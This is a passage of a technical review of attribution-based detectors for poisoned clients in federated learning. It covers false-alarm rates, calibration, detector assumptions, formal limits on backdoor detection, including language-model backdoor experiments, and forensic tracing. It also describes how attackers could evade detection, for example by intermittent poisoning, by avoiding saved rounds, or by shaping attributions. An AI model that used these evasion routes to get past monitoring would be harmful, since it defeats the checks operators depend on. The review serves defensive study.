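| 2% | 20 | 239 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 244 | 0.4% |

When 2% of clients are attackers, the detector catches nearly all of them, but more than 12 of every 13 accusations are false. To bring the share of correct accusations back to 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 24.4% to 0.5%.

The true figures could be even worse when attackers are rare. SHERPA's attackers raise the average score, which helps honest clients stay below it. With fewer attackers, the average falls and more honest clients may exceed it. This is a second reason that tests in which half the clients are malicious overstate how well this kind of detector works.

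### A hundred rounds of testing

The server repeats the test every round, so false alarms accumulate even when the false-positive rate is low. If an honest client is flagged with probability f in each round, independently of other rounds, its chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰.

| False-positive rate per round | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
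| 0.05% | 5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2.3% (normal scores, two standard deviations) | 90% |
| 4.8% (exponential gaps, RAB²-DEF's cut-off) | 99% |
| 24.4% (SHERPA on NSL-KDD) | Almost 100% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on the penalty. A server loses little if it only leaves out the flagged update, but ZTA-FL also quarantines the client. Each client has a trust score between 0 and 1, which a SHAP alarm halves, and a score below 0.6 leads to quarantine. A single alarm is always enough, since it lowers even a perfect score to 0.5. The client must then pass five identity checks in a row before it can return. With a false-positive rate of 8.2% and one check per round, an honest client gets an alarm about every 12 rounds of participation and then misses five rounds. Counting the flagged updates, the server loses about a third of that client's contributions.

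In practice, alarms in different rounds are not independent. A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean that every honest client gets about five alarms in 100 rounds, or that the same 5% of honest clients get an alarm in every round. In the first case, banning clients after one alarm would eventually remove almost all of them. In the second, even just skipping flagged updates would permanently exclude clients with unusual data from training. An operator should therefore record false alarms per client as well as the overall rate.

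A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but also lowers the maximum share of clients the server can remove, which is set by Cantelli's inequality. For normally distributed scores, a false-positive rate of 0.05% requires a cut-off 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. With that cut-off, the server can remove at most 8.4% of the clients. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation therefore cannot both keep false alarms low over 100 rounds and remove a large group of attackers.

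Another approach is to set the false-positive rate for the whole run. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tests this in simulations with ten clients and 500 steps. With no attack, the method raised a false alarm in 4.6% of complete runs. Keeping false alarms this rare delays detection. When half the clients' parameters shifted by 1 unit at step 250, the method detected 96.6% of attacks, but on average not until step 412. With a shift of 3 units, it detected every attack, at step 335 on average. With a shift of 0.5, it detected only 17.2%.

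### Medians instead of means

Several recent detectors set cut-offs using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the mean and standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. *TinyGuard* (2026) and *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) both use this method. Neither uses attributions, but the calculation works for any score.

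For example, seven honest clients have ZTA-FL scores of 0.85, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93, and three attackers have 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44. The mean is 0.749, the standard deviation is 0.217 and the usual cut-off is 0.32, so every attacker passes. The median is 0.875, the MAD is 0.030 and the adjusted scale is 0.044. A cut-off at the median minus twice the adjusted scale is 0.79, which removes the attackers and keeps the honest clients.

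This works only while honest clients form a clear majority of the round. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) states this condition and notes that the share of attackers varies when the server selects clients at random. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, attackers are the majority in about 5% of rounds, and the median in those rounds reflects their scores.

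Using medians also makes it more likely that honest minorities are flagged. If the three low scores belong to hospitals with an unusual scanner, the new cut-off removes them, though the old one did not. When most clients have almost identical scores, the MAD is close to zero and trivial differences look extreme. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* therefore switches to the standard deviation when the MAD is too small, and sets a minimum for the scale.

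A detector should take the median across clients, not across features. *FedLNS* (2026), which protects federated language models, standardises each coordinate of a client's vector and uses the median deviation as the client's score. If an attribution detector did the same, a client with deviations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 9 and 12 on five features would score 0.5. It would get the same score if the two largest deviations were almost normal, so the detector would miss an attack on a few features or classes.

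### Calibration by training stage

To keep attackers' scores from affecting the cut-off, a server can set it using runs without attackers. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection* uses a chosen quantile of the scores from such development runs and keeps the cut-off fixed throughout deployment. The operator can then choose the false-positive rate rather than accept the rate that a formula happens to produce, provided that the deployment resembles the development runs.

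A single cut-off for all of training works poorly for attributions because they change most at the start. The table uses the gaps of the slower honest client and the label flipper from the two-feature model. Suppose the operator sets the cut-off at 1.5 times the largest honest gap.

| Round | Honest gap | Attacker's gap | Cut-off kept from round 1 | Cut-off for this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
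| 2 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The cut-off from round 1 never catches the attacker, while separate cut-offs for each stage of training catch it from round 2. A cut-off from round 5 would flag the slower honest client in each of the first four rounds. It's better to define the stages by validation loss than by round number, because another run may learn faster or slower.

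GShield shows how hard it is to calibrate early. Its clean period lasts at most 15 rounds, but Sameera and colleagues found that their models needed about 50 to converge. A longer clean period didn't reliably help. With a quarter of the clients malicious, extending the period from five rounds to 15 lowered recognition of the attacked class from 76.8% to 62.3% on one network dataset and raised it from 83.7% to 91.2% on another.

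Strict cut-offs require many scores from honest clients. If an operator has m such scores from one stage, a new score from the same population has a probability of 1 / (m + 1) of being more extreme than all of them. The operator therefore needs 199 scores for a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 1,999 for 0.05%. Ten rounds with 20 clients provide 200 scores, but if each client's score hardly changes between rounds, the 200 scores contain little more information than 20 would. The calibration clients must also include some with the kinds of unusual data that will occur in use. This raises the cut-off, so some attackers will pass.

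A threshold that meets its target for false quarantines in calibration may not meet it during an attack. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) set a target of at most 3.0% and measured 2.6% on normal requests in a simulation. With 20% malicious clients, the system accepted 88.9% of honest updates and 18.7% of compromised ones. It therefore rejected 11.1% of honest updates, though it may have rejected some for reasons other than quarantine. At these rates, about a third of the rejected updates were honest.

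A server can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of honest clients among those it flags, instead of the false-positive rate. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for machines that exchange updates with their neighbours. Each machine splits some of its data in half and computes a gradient from each half.

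Methods of this type usually multiply a client's deviations from the consensus in the two halves. An honest client's deviations are random, so the product is as likely to be negative as positive. An attacker deviates in the same direction in both halves, which gives a large positive product. If the product is above 3 for 12 clients and below −3 for one, about one of the 12 is probably honest. The guarantee requires all honest clients to draw their data from the same distribution. An honest client with skewed data also deviates in the same direction in both halves, so the method would treat it as an attacker.

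### Pooling evidence over rounds

A server can also wait for several alarms before it acts. *DROP* (2025) penalizes clients for suspicious updates and rewards them for normal ones, partly to allow for false positives and partly because attackers may outnumber honest clients in individual rounds. As long as attackers are a minority overall, honest clients' rewards should outweigh their penalties over time.

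The benefit depends on why honest clients get alarms. Suppose the server uses SHERPA's NSL-KDD rates, 2% of the clients are malicious, and the server accuses a client only if it gets at least seven alarms in ten rounds. Nearly every attacker that poisons in all ten rounds will get that many. The table compares three possible causes of false alarms, each with the same overall false-positive rate of 24.4%.

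| Cause of false alarms | Honest clients accused | Accused clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with the same rate for every honest client | 0.3% | 87% |
| 5% of honest clients get an alarm in 90% of rounds, and the others in 21% | 5.0% | 29% |
| The same 24.4% of honest clients get an alarm every time | 24.4% | 8% |

If the false alarms are due to chance, pooling alarms before accusing a client raises the share of correct accusations from under 8% to 87%. If the same clients get every false alarm, pooling doesn't help. In the middle case, pooling clears almost all ordinary clients, but about 48 of every 1,000 clients are still wrongly accused, and these are honest clients that behave unusually. The SHERPA results don't include alarms per client, so we don't know which case applies.

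Waiting for a seventh alarm also gives attackers time. A client that poisons every round can do damage for at least six rounds first, and one that poisons six rounds in ten may never reach the limit. Adding up small changes instead of counting alarms helps against slow attacks. In preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, a running total of SHAP changes detected slow poisoning after about 20 rounds, compared with more than 50 when each round was checked separately. It also produced more false alarms, because the total grows during ordinary learning too.

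## What the detectors assume and when the assumptions fail

A threshold can flag a poisoned model only if poisoning changes the model's score. Whether the score changes, and whether the server can interpret the change correctly, depends on six assumptions.

- Poisoning changes the attributions on the reference inputs.
- The reference inputs are clean and representative.
- Honest clients' attributions resemble one another.
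- Enough of the clients are honest.
- Attributions reflect what the model does.
- The attacker does not adapt to the detector.

Not every detector needs all six. SHERPA's printed scoring rule, for example, can handle a majority of attackers if they use random labels.

### Poisoning changes the attributions

According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, MOAT, the z-score detector, assumes that malicious and benign models differ in their SHAP features. The reasoning is that poisoning changes what a model computes, and Shapley values depend on what it computes. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues extend this reasoning to backdoors and expect RAB²-DEF to identify backdoored models because it doesn't rely on accuracy. ZTA-FL's detection theorem makes the premise an explicit condition.

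A small example shows that the premise can fail. One model computes 2a + b, and a second computes 2a + b + 5c, where c is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose c is 0 in every reference input and in the baseline. To calculate v(S), the server runs the model on an input that takes the features in S from the reference input and the rest from the baseline. Since c is 0 in both, the two models give the same v(S) for every set S. Shapley's formula uses no other information about the model, so the two models have the same Shapley values.

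The table uses a baseline of zero for all three features.

| Input (a, b, c) | Model | Output | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 2a + b | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 2a + b + 5c | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 2a + b | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 2a + b + 5c | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The same proof works for any two models, however complicated, that agree on every input the explainer runs. Better clustering, a lower threshold, or a record of earlier rounds cannot help, because the server has identical numbers for both models.

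The proof doesn't cover every attribution method. A plain gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in c, even where c is 0, and here it is 0 in the first model and 5 in the second. But the gradient reflects only small changes, so matching gradients would not rule out a backdoor.

The baseline condition also matters. If the server averages over 100 background examples and one of them has c = 1, c gets an attribution of 5 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.05 in the second model. Differences between honest clients could easily hide a value that small. Adding random inputs to the background is unlikely to help. If the trigger is a fixed pattern of ten black-or-white pixels, about one random image in 1,024 contains it, and with 30 pixels, about one in a billion does.

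### Why some backdoors still show

The proof shows only that a backdoor can leave attributions unchanged. Training on images with a trigger can still change the attributions for ordinary images as a side effect, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for both.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, measured such side effects on two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. They added an artefact to one class of training images so that a model could use it as a shortcut. The artefact was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe or random noise. For each artefact, they trained 100 models on these images and 100 on clean ones. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their heatmaps, using 70 models from each group, and tested it on the other 30 from each.

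The table gives the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. "Unrelated images" have no artefact and belong to the other classes.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

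Heatmaps can therefore contain traces of a shortcut even on images where a person would notice nothing unusual. This is good evidence for the premise when models come from ordinary training. But the classifier had learned from other models with the same artefact, whereas a server doesn't know an attacker's trigger in advance. And nobody had trained these models to hide the shortcut.

Success against one visible pattern doesn't show that a detector will work in other settings. On unrelated images, the classifier's accuracy for the same kind of corner square was 100% with one dataset and 59% with the other. The classifier detected the side effects, which depend on the data and the training as well as the pattern. In the RAB²-DEF experiments, the backdoor attackers also seem to have boosted their updates, which would have enlarged any side effects. If an experimenter includes the pattern in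 the reference images, the test no longer represents a server that doesn't know what to look for.

### Formal limits on detecting backdoors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether a detector could find any backdoor without knowing anything about the attacker. In their setting, the attacker replaces some training examples with examples from another distribution. In their main theorem, the detector has the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples, neither of which a federated server has.

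Even this detector fails in general. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than a coin flip. If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, the training set must contain at least

N = −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (βK − 1) L), with L = ln(1 / 2α)

examples. Here α is the error rate the detector must achieve, and β is the largest allowed overlap between clean and backdoored data (0 for none, 1 for complete overlap).

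Suppose α is 10% and β is 0.5. Records with ten yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label have K = 2,048 possible values, so N is about 40. Black-and-white digit images with 784 pixels and ten labels have about 10²³⁷ possible values, so N exceeds 10¹¹⁸. If clean examples can be anything and backdoored ones come from an unknown half of the possible values, the detector needs examples to repeat, so N grows with the square root of K, as in the birthday problem.

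This result is consistent with the successes of real detectors. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they prove that it is always possible if clean and backdoored examples never overlap. They conclude that every successful detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not. A detector that compares clients still needs such an assumption. If the honest clients share one distribution, their models can reveal at most that distribution, which the theorem already assumes the detector has.

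A second limit comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an untrusted company to train its loan model. They prove that the company can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. In the 2a + b example, the server might have found the trigger by choosing better reference inputs. With this kind of backdoor, no feasible search would find such inputs, so attributions based only on the outputs of the original and backdoored models would always agree.

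A server that can read the parameters has more information, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even the full parameters and training data don't reveal the backdoor in two special kinds of model that use random features. Neither result applies directly to federated learning. In the paper's example, the bank receives a finished model, whereas a federated client must start from the server's parameters and keep to its architecture, and the server then averages the client's model with others. The paper shows that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training, but this doesn't establish that it would survive averaging.

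*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it when computing power is unlimited. When computing power is limited, defence is easier, but it becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough that their workings can be concealed.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, installation and recovery of the rule rose together when it used a simple secret key, and both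 stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard.

The result applies to clients that poison their labels and then train as instructed, not to those that edit their parameters directly. It also concerns recovering a trigger rule when it is already known which inputs activate the trigger. A server usually doesn't have such inputs when it first decides whether to flag a client. Kaneko's method would be more useful after an incident, when the operator has collected inputs that caused the error.

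### The reference inputs are clean and representative

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise that to confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, one must use inputs that contain the shortcut and explain the class it points to. Clean inputs contain no triggers, so a server searching for backdoors can meet these two requirements only if it already suspects a particular pattern.

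Ordinary but rare features cause a similar problem. If a feature appears in 1% of the data, there is a 90% chance that none of ten randomly chosen reference inputs contains it. The server would need 299 inputs for a 95% chance of including it. If no reference input contains the feature, a client could poison its examples with that feature without changing the attributions the server measures.

The server also can't check whether its inputs represent the clients' data, because federated learning keeps that data hidden. It could ask clients to contribute reference examples, but then attackers could contribute some too. Wrong labels would do little harm to SHERPA or RAB²-DEF, whose attributions don't depend on the true labels. Altered images would do more harm, since every client's score depends on them.

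### Honest clients resemble one another

Skewed data is the familiar reason that honest clients differ, but their attributions can differ even when their data are the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. Suppose two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, so it can't be the same for both models, as stability requires. Ranking the features as tied would give both models the same ranking, but a complete ranking can't have ties.

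For example, suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and the correct output is that reading. One model can put all its weight on the first sensor and another on the second. Their predictions are identical on every real input, but for a reading of 1 and a baseline of 0, their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

As with random seeds, the clients' shared starting point gives some protection. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights of two identical features by the same amount. If every client starts from weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and trains until the weights add up to 1, every client ends with 0.6 and 0.4. The problem returns when the server compares clients with a model it trained separately, or when clients train decision trees, which don't adjust a shared set of weights. For gradient-boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility*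 derives a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five, although the paper adjusts this formula to fit its experiments.

Summing the attributions of strongly correlated features before comparing clients would help. In the sensor example, the pair's total is then 1 in both models. However, the server can no longer detect an attack that shifts weight from one sensor to the other.

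### Enough clients are honest

Comparing clients with each other cannot by itself identify an attacking majority. If seven of ten clients swap the labels 1 and 7, the server receives the same ten models as it would if those seven had labelled correctly and the other three were the attackers, so no clustering method or threshold can distinguish the two cases.

Inghilleri (2024), in *Xplain*, reports that an explanation-based defence for network-intrusion detection averaged an F1 score of 91.8% with neural networks, even with 70% of the clients compromised. The tests used three public datasets, with both similar and skewed client data. Inghilleri also reports that the defence detects changes in a client's behaviour immediately, which suggests that it uses more than a comparison within one round.

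The abstract doesn't specify whether the F1 score measures how well the defence finds compromised clients or how well the final model finds intrusions. If it measures how well the defence finds compromised clients, then with 70% of clients compromised, a detector that flagged every client would already score 82%, because its precision would be 70% and its recall 100%. The improvement would then be real but smaller than it looks from the headline figure.

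### Attributions reflect what the model does

Shapley values summarise many outputs in a few numbers, so models that behave differently can have the same Shapley values. For example, two fraud models might each use one feature, the amount paid, with a baseline of €0. Model A's score rises steadily from 10 at €0 to 30 at €100. Model B's score rises from 10 at €0 to 40 at €50, then falls to 30 at €100. For a payment of €100, the amount's Shapley value is 20 in both models, but a slightly larger payment would raise A's score and lower B's.

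Two models can also have different attributions for an input they treat identically. Model C matches A at and around €100 but gives a score of 25 at €0, so its attribution for €100 is 5, and a detector would measure a large difference between A and C. This could cause false alarms with digit images and a black baseline, because no client trains on black images and honest models may give different outputs for them.

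*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are unavoidable for any method whose attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline and treat separate features separately. SHAP and integrated gradients (which averages gradients between a baseline and the input) both qualify. For neural networks and other flexible models, a user who has only these attributions can't be sure of doing better than a guess at how the output responds to a feature near the input. This is a worst-case result, so extra knowledge about the data or training could still make attributions useful.

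Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, with ten training runs for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. They recommend running the model many times with the feature changed and recording the outputs.

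A detector has an easier task than people who use attributions to interpret a model, because it only has to detect that two models differ. If the server computes attributions for both models with the same inputs, baseline and random samples, different attributions prove that the models differ somewhere, but not that the difference is harmful.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions reveal a shortcut. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of young children and trained a model that relied on the tag to estimate bone age. They compared its heatmaps with those of a normal model, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the tag.

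| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that attributions can confirm a known, visible shortcut. The second shows the risk of false alarms, because the normal model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag even though the model did not use it. With dog photos and plain gradients, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the tag-reliant model's (0.71). The methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which is less visible.

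The scores in the third row are hard to interpret, though Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so three of the four methods gave quite different maps for the two models. Without a comparison between two normal models, we can't tell whether the shortcut caused the difference. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier suggests that such maps may contain useful information in a form that people don't recognise.

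A study with 200 participants supports this. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only when participants were shown results from a method that tests for a named concept and knew what to look for.

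### The attacker does not adapt

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji and colleagues compared a global model trained by ten honest clients with one trained by nine honest clients and one malicious one. The malicious client tried to make the global model classify a particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. The two models' explanations were nearly indistinguishable. The attacker had tried to keep its accuracy and its update looking normal but had not tried to match the explanations, so their similarity apparently took no extra effort.

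The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison was made by eye, on one image, and used global models instead of the attacker's submission. A numerical comparison of client models might have shown a difference.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack on the explanations themselves. Malicious clients altered the colours of their training images but kept the correct labels. Over many rounds, the global model's Grad-CAM heatmaps moved away from the relevant parts of the image, while its predictions mostly stayed the same. The table gives results after 50 rounds on small photos (CIFAR-10) and on outdoor photos with and without fire.

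| Malicious clients | Photos: predictions unchanged | Photos: heatmap similarity | Fire: predictions unchanged | Fire: heatmap similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 1.00 | 98.4% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 98.7% | 0.63 | 94.9% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 98.1% | 0.39 | 95.1% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 98.6% | 0.32 | 95.6% | 0.35 |

The similarity of exactly 1.00 without attackers, with a standard deviation of zero, must come from comparing the clean model with itself. A second clean training run would have produced somewhat different heatmaps, so part of the drop to 0.63 may be ordinary variation. The further drop in similarity as the share of attackers grows is better evidence of an effect. The abstract describes the prediction figures as accuracy above 96%, but they measure agreement. On the hardest dataset, the clean model classified only 61.8% of images correctly.

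This attack shows that attributions can change while predictions stay the same, but this is the kind of change an attribution detector is designed to catch. Riya and colleagues suggest monitoring heatmaps on held-out images from round to round. An honest client with a badly calibrated camera might also cause a colour shift, so an alarm would still need investigation.

Neither experiment tested an attribution detector against an attacker who knew about it. The main tests of the detectors themselves used the following attacks.

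| System | Attacks | How far the attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Random labels, relabelled faces | Paused for two rounds at a time in one test |
| RAB²-DEF | Label flipping, random weights, backdoors | Not to the explanations |
| Random forests | Random data, scrambled features, flipped labels | Not to the explanations |
| Behavioural Shields | Added noise, reversed training, label flipping and others | Not to the explanations |
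| xFedAlign | False attributions | Kept their training loss normal |

xFedAlign comes closest to a test with an adaptive attacker, but it aligns explanations instead of detecting poisoned models, and its attackers didn't try to change predictions. No published test appears to include an attacker that poisons a model's predictions while also shaping its attributions to pass SHERPA, RAB²-DEF or either of the detectors that follow rounds. Their detection rates therefore apply to attackers who ignore the detector.

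Defenders can reply that having to match both predictions and explanations constrains an attacker. Shapley values add up to the change in output from the baseline, so if two models have equal baseline outputs and their attributions for an image differ by at most 0.05 in total, their outputs for that image also differ by at most 0.05. An attacker who lowers the probability of "7" on a reference image from 0.98 to 0.02 without changing the baseline output must therefore change the attributions by at least 0.96 in total. This means that exact Shapley values will reveal label flipping that affects the model's outputs on the reference inputs.

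The server could detect such a large change from predictions alone. Checking attributions also requires the model to reach the same output for similar reasons. The attacker's main options are then to make small changes or changes that affect only inputs unlike the reference inputs.

Avoiding detection can also slow an attack, though the delay was short in the experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues. The crude version of their attack gave the global model 93% confidence in the wrong label by round 3, but checks of accuracy and update statistics could detect it. The stealthy version had reached only 34% by round 3, then rose to 88% one round later.

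The detectors are better suited to accidental corruption, since nobody disguises the errors from a broken sensor or a faulty labelling tool. Riya and colleagues also tried random colour changes, which an honest client's faulty camera might produce. Changes strong enough to lower heatmap similarity below 0.6 also severely damaged accuracy, so a server could have noticed the problem from either measure.

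## Checking an alarm and testing a detector

Most flagged clients may be honest when attacks are rare, and the main attribution detectors have not been tested against attackers who adapt to them. The server's operator should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Five checks on a flagged client

The check that takes the least work is to repeat the explanation. The server draws new reference inputs and recomputes every client's attributions, then repeats this with a different kind of method, such as one that hides parts of the image instead of using gradients. If the flagged client no longer stands out, the alarm came from the choice of inputs or method. The operator should fix the number of repeats in advance, because a server that keeps drawing new inputs may eventually find a set on which an attacker looks normal.

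Next, the server compares the client with its earlier rounds and with clients that hold similar data. If a hospital has looked unusual since its first round, and two others with the same scanner look unusual in the same way, the scanner is the likely reason. The list of similar clients should come from a source outside the training process, such as an equipment register, so that colluding attackers can't vouch for each other. A steady history rules out a recent change, but not an attack that began in the first round.

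Signals that don't use explanations can then show whether the model does harm. With labelled inputs, the server can count each model's errors in each class, and the length of an update can reveal boosting. *BRFID* (2026) describes a test in which one of three clients flipped labels. The combined model's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, because 200 honest decision trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones, but the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell steadily as it flipped more labels. A server without real data can use synthetic examples. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, which constructs 100 examples from the global models of the first 25 to 30 rounds and looks for clients with unusual losses on them. Normal results on all these signals make crude label flipping unlikely, but a backdoor remains possible.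 Abnormal results show that the model is bad for the average, but the cause could be a faulty labelling tool rather than an attack.

During the investigation, the server can reduce the client's weight. It should also limit the length of the client's update, or the client can cancel the reduction by boosting. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged model only for the current round, because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. The server can also compare the global models averaged with and without the client, which measures the client's effect but not its cause.

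Finally, the operator asks the client what changed in its data. A new scanner or a software update may explain the alarm, and the operator can check that explanation against a sample of records. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey focused on accountability, a response to poisoning needs evidence of who acted, what changed and when, and others must be able to verify it. Such evidence is hard to get when the data stay with the client. A dishonest server can also alter clients' weights or collude with some clients, according to the survey, so the server's records may need checking too.

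None of these checks shows intent. Wrong labels may come from a hacked device whose owner knows nothing about it, and even deliberate poisoning may be defensive. *Poison to Detect* (2025) describes honest clients that flip labels or plant backdoors to test whether the server is overfitting the global model to their data. A server with a robust aggregation rule may flag these clients as attackers.

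### FLForensics

Sometimes the first sign of an attack is an error in a model already in use. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) introduces FLForensics, which traces such an error to the clients that caused it. The method uses stored updates and does not compute attributions for input features.

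Suppose a model reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. During training, the server saved the global model and the clients' updates in some of the rounds. FLForensics first gives each client an influence score:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which client i took part. Here x is the misread image, y the wrong label, and ℓ the loss, which is low when the model gives x the label y. The global model is wₜ, the learning rate is αₜ, and the client's update is gᵢ,ₜ, which the server scales to length 1 so that boosting doesn't inflate the score. A positive score means the client's updates pushed the model towards the error.

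Honest clients with many speed-limit signs can also score high, because their updates push all images towards that label. The server therefore computes another score, s′ᵢ, using a random image instead of the stop sign. Attackers should score high on the stop sign only, while honest clients with many speed-limit signs should score high on both images.

In its second step, FLForensics clusters the clients by their two scores, s and s′, with HDBSCAN and keeps the clusters whose average s is positive. It divides each cluster's average s′ by its average s, and flags the cluster if this ratio is at most the ratio for all kept clusters combined. The following example has 100 clients.

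| Clients | Number | Average s | Average s′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Honest, many speed-limit signs | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Other honest clients | 70 | −2 | −3 | Not used |

The combined ratio is (20 × 1 + 10 × 5) / (20 × 6 + 10 × 4) = 0.44, so the server flags only the attackers. But without attackers, the ten honest clients would form the only cluster with a positive s. Their ratio would equal the combined ratio, and the server would flag all ten.

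The published results fit this calculation. When Jia and colleagues used triggers that failed to create a backdoor, FLForensics missed every attacker and flagged ten of the 80 honest clients (12.5%). An operator should therefore first confirm that the error comes from an attack. Jia and colleagues adapted the method to check this, and it correctly classified 96% of attack-caused errors and 98% of ordinary ones. If one in 100 reported errors comes from an attack, about two thirds of the errors it attributes to attacks are still ordinary mistakes.

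Jia and colleagues also prove that attackers have a smaller gap s′ − s than honest clients. They assume that the loss is linear near the current model and that all clients take part in every saved round. They define an attacker as a client whose updates lower the loss for the wrong answer at least as much as honest updates do, and the loss for the other input no more than honest updates do. The result follows almost directly from this definition, which would also cover an honest client with mislabelled stop signs.

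The main experiments covered five datasets and three attacks, with a fifth of the clients malicious. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of attackers. Without s′, it flagged at least 10% of honest clients in 13 of the 15. Storing the updates took between 3 and 22 gigabytes. In one case, retraining without the flagged clients cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

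Intermittent attacks are harder to trace. FLForensics missed 35% of attackers who poisoned each round with a probability of 20%, and the backdoor still worked on 20% of the images with the trigger. FLForensics found every attacker who poisoned every second or every fifth round, but the server saved every tenth round, so these schedules would hit either all the saved rounds or none. The perfect results suggest that they hit all of them. Attackers who avoided the saved rounds would leave only clean updates in the record, so a server should choose which rounds to save at random and keep the choice secret. FLForensics also fails against attacks that only lower accuracy, because they have no particular target.

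### FLTracer

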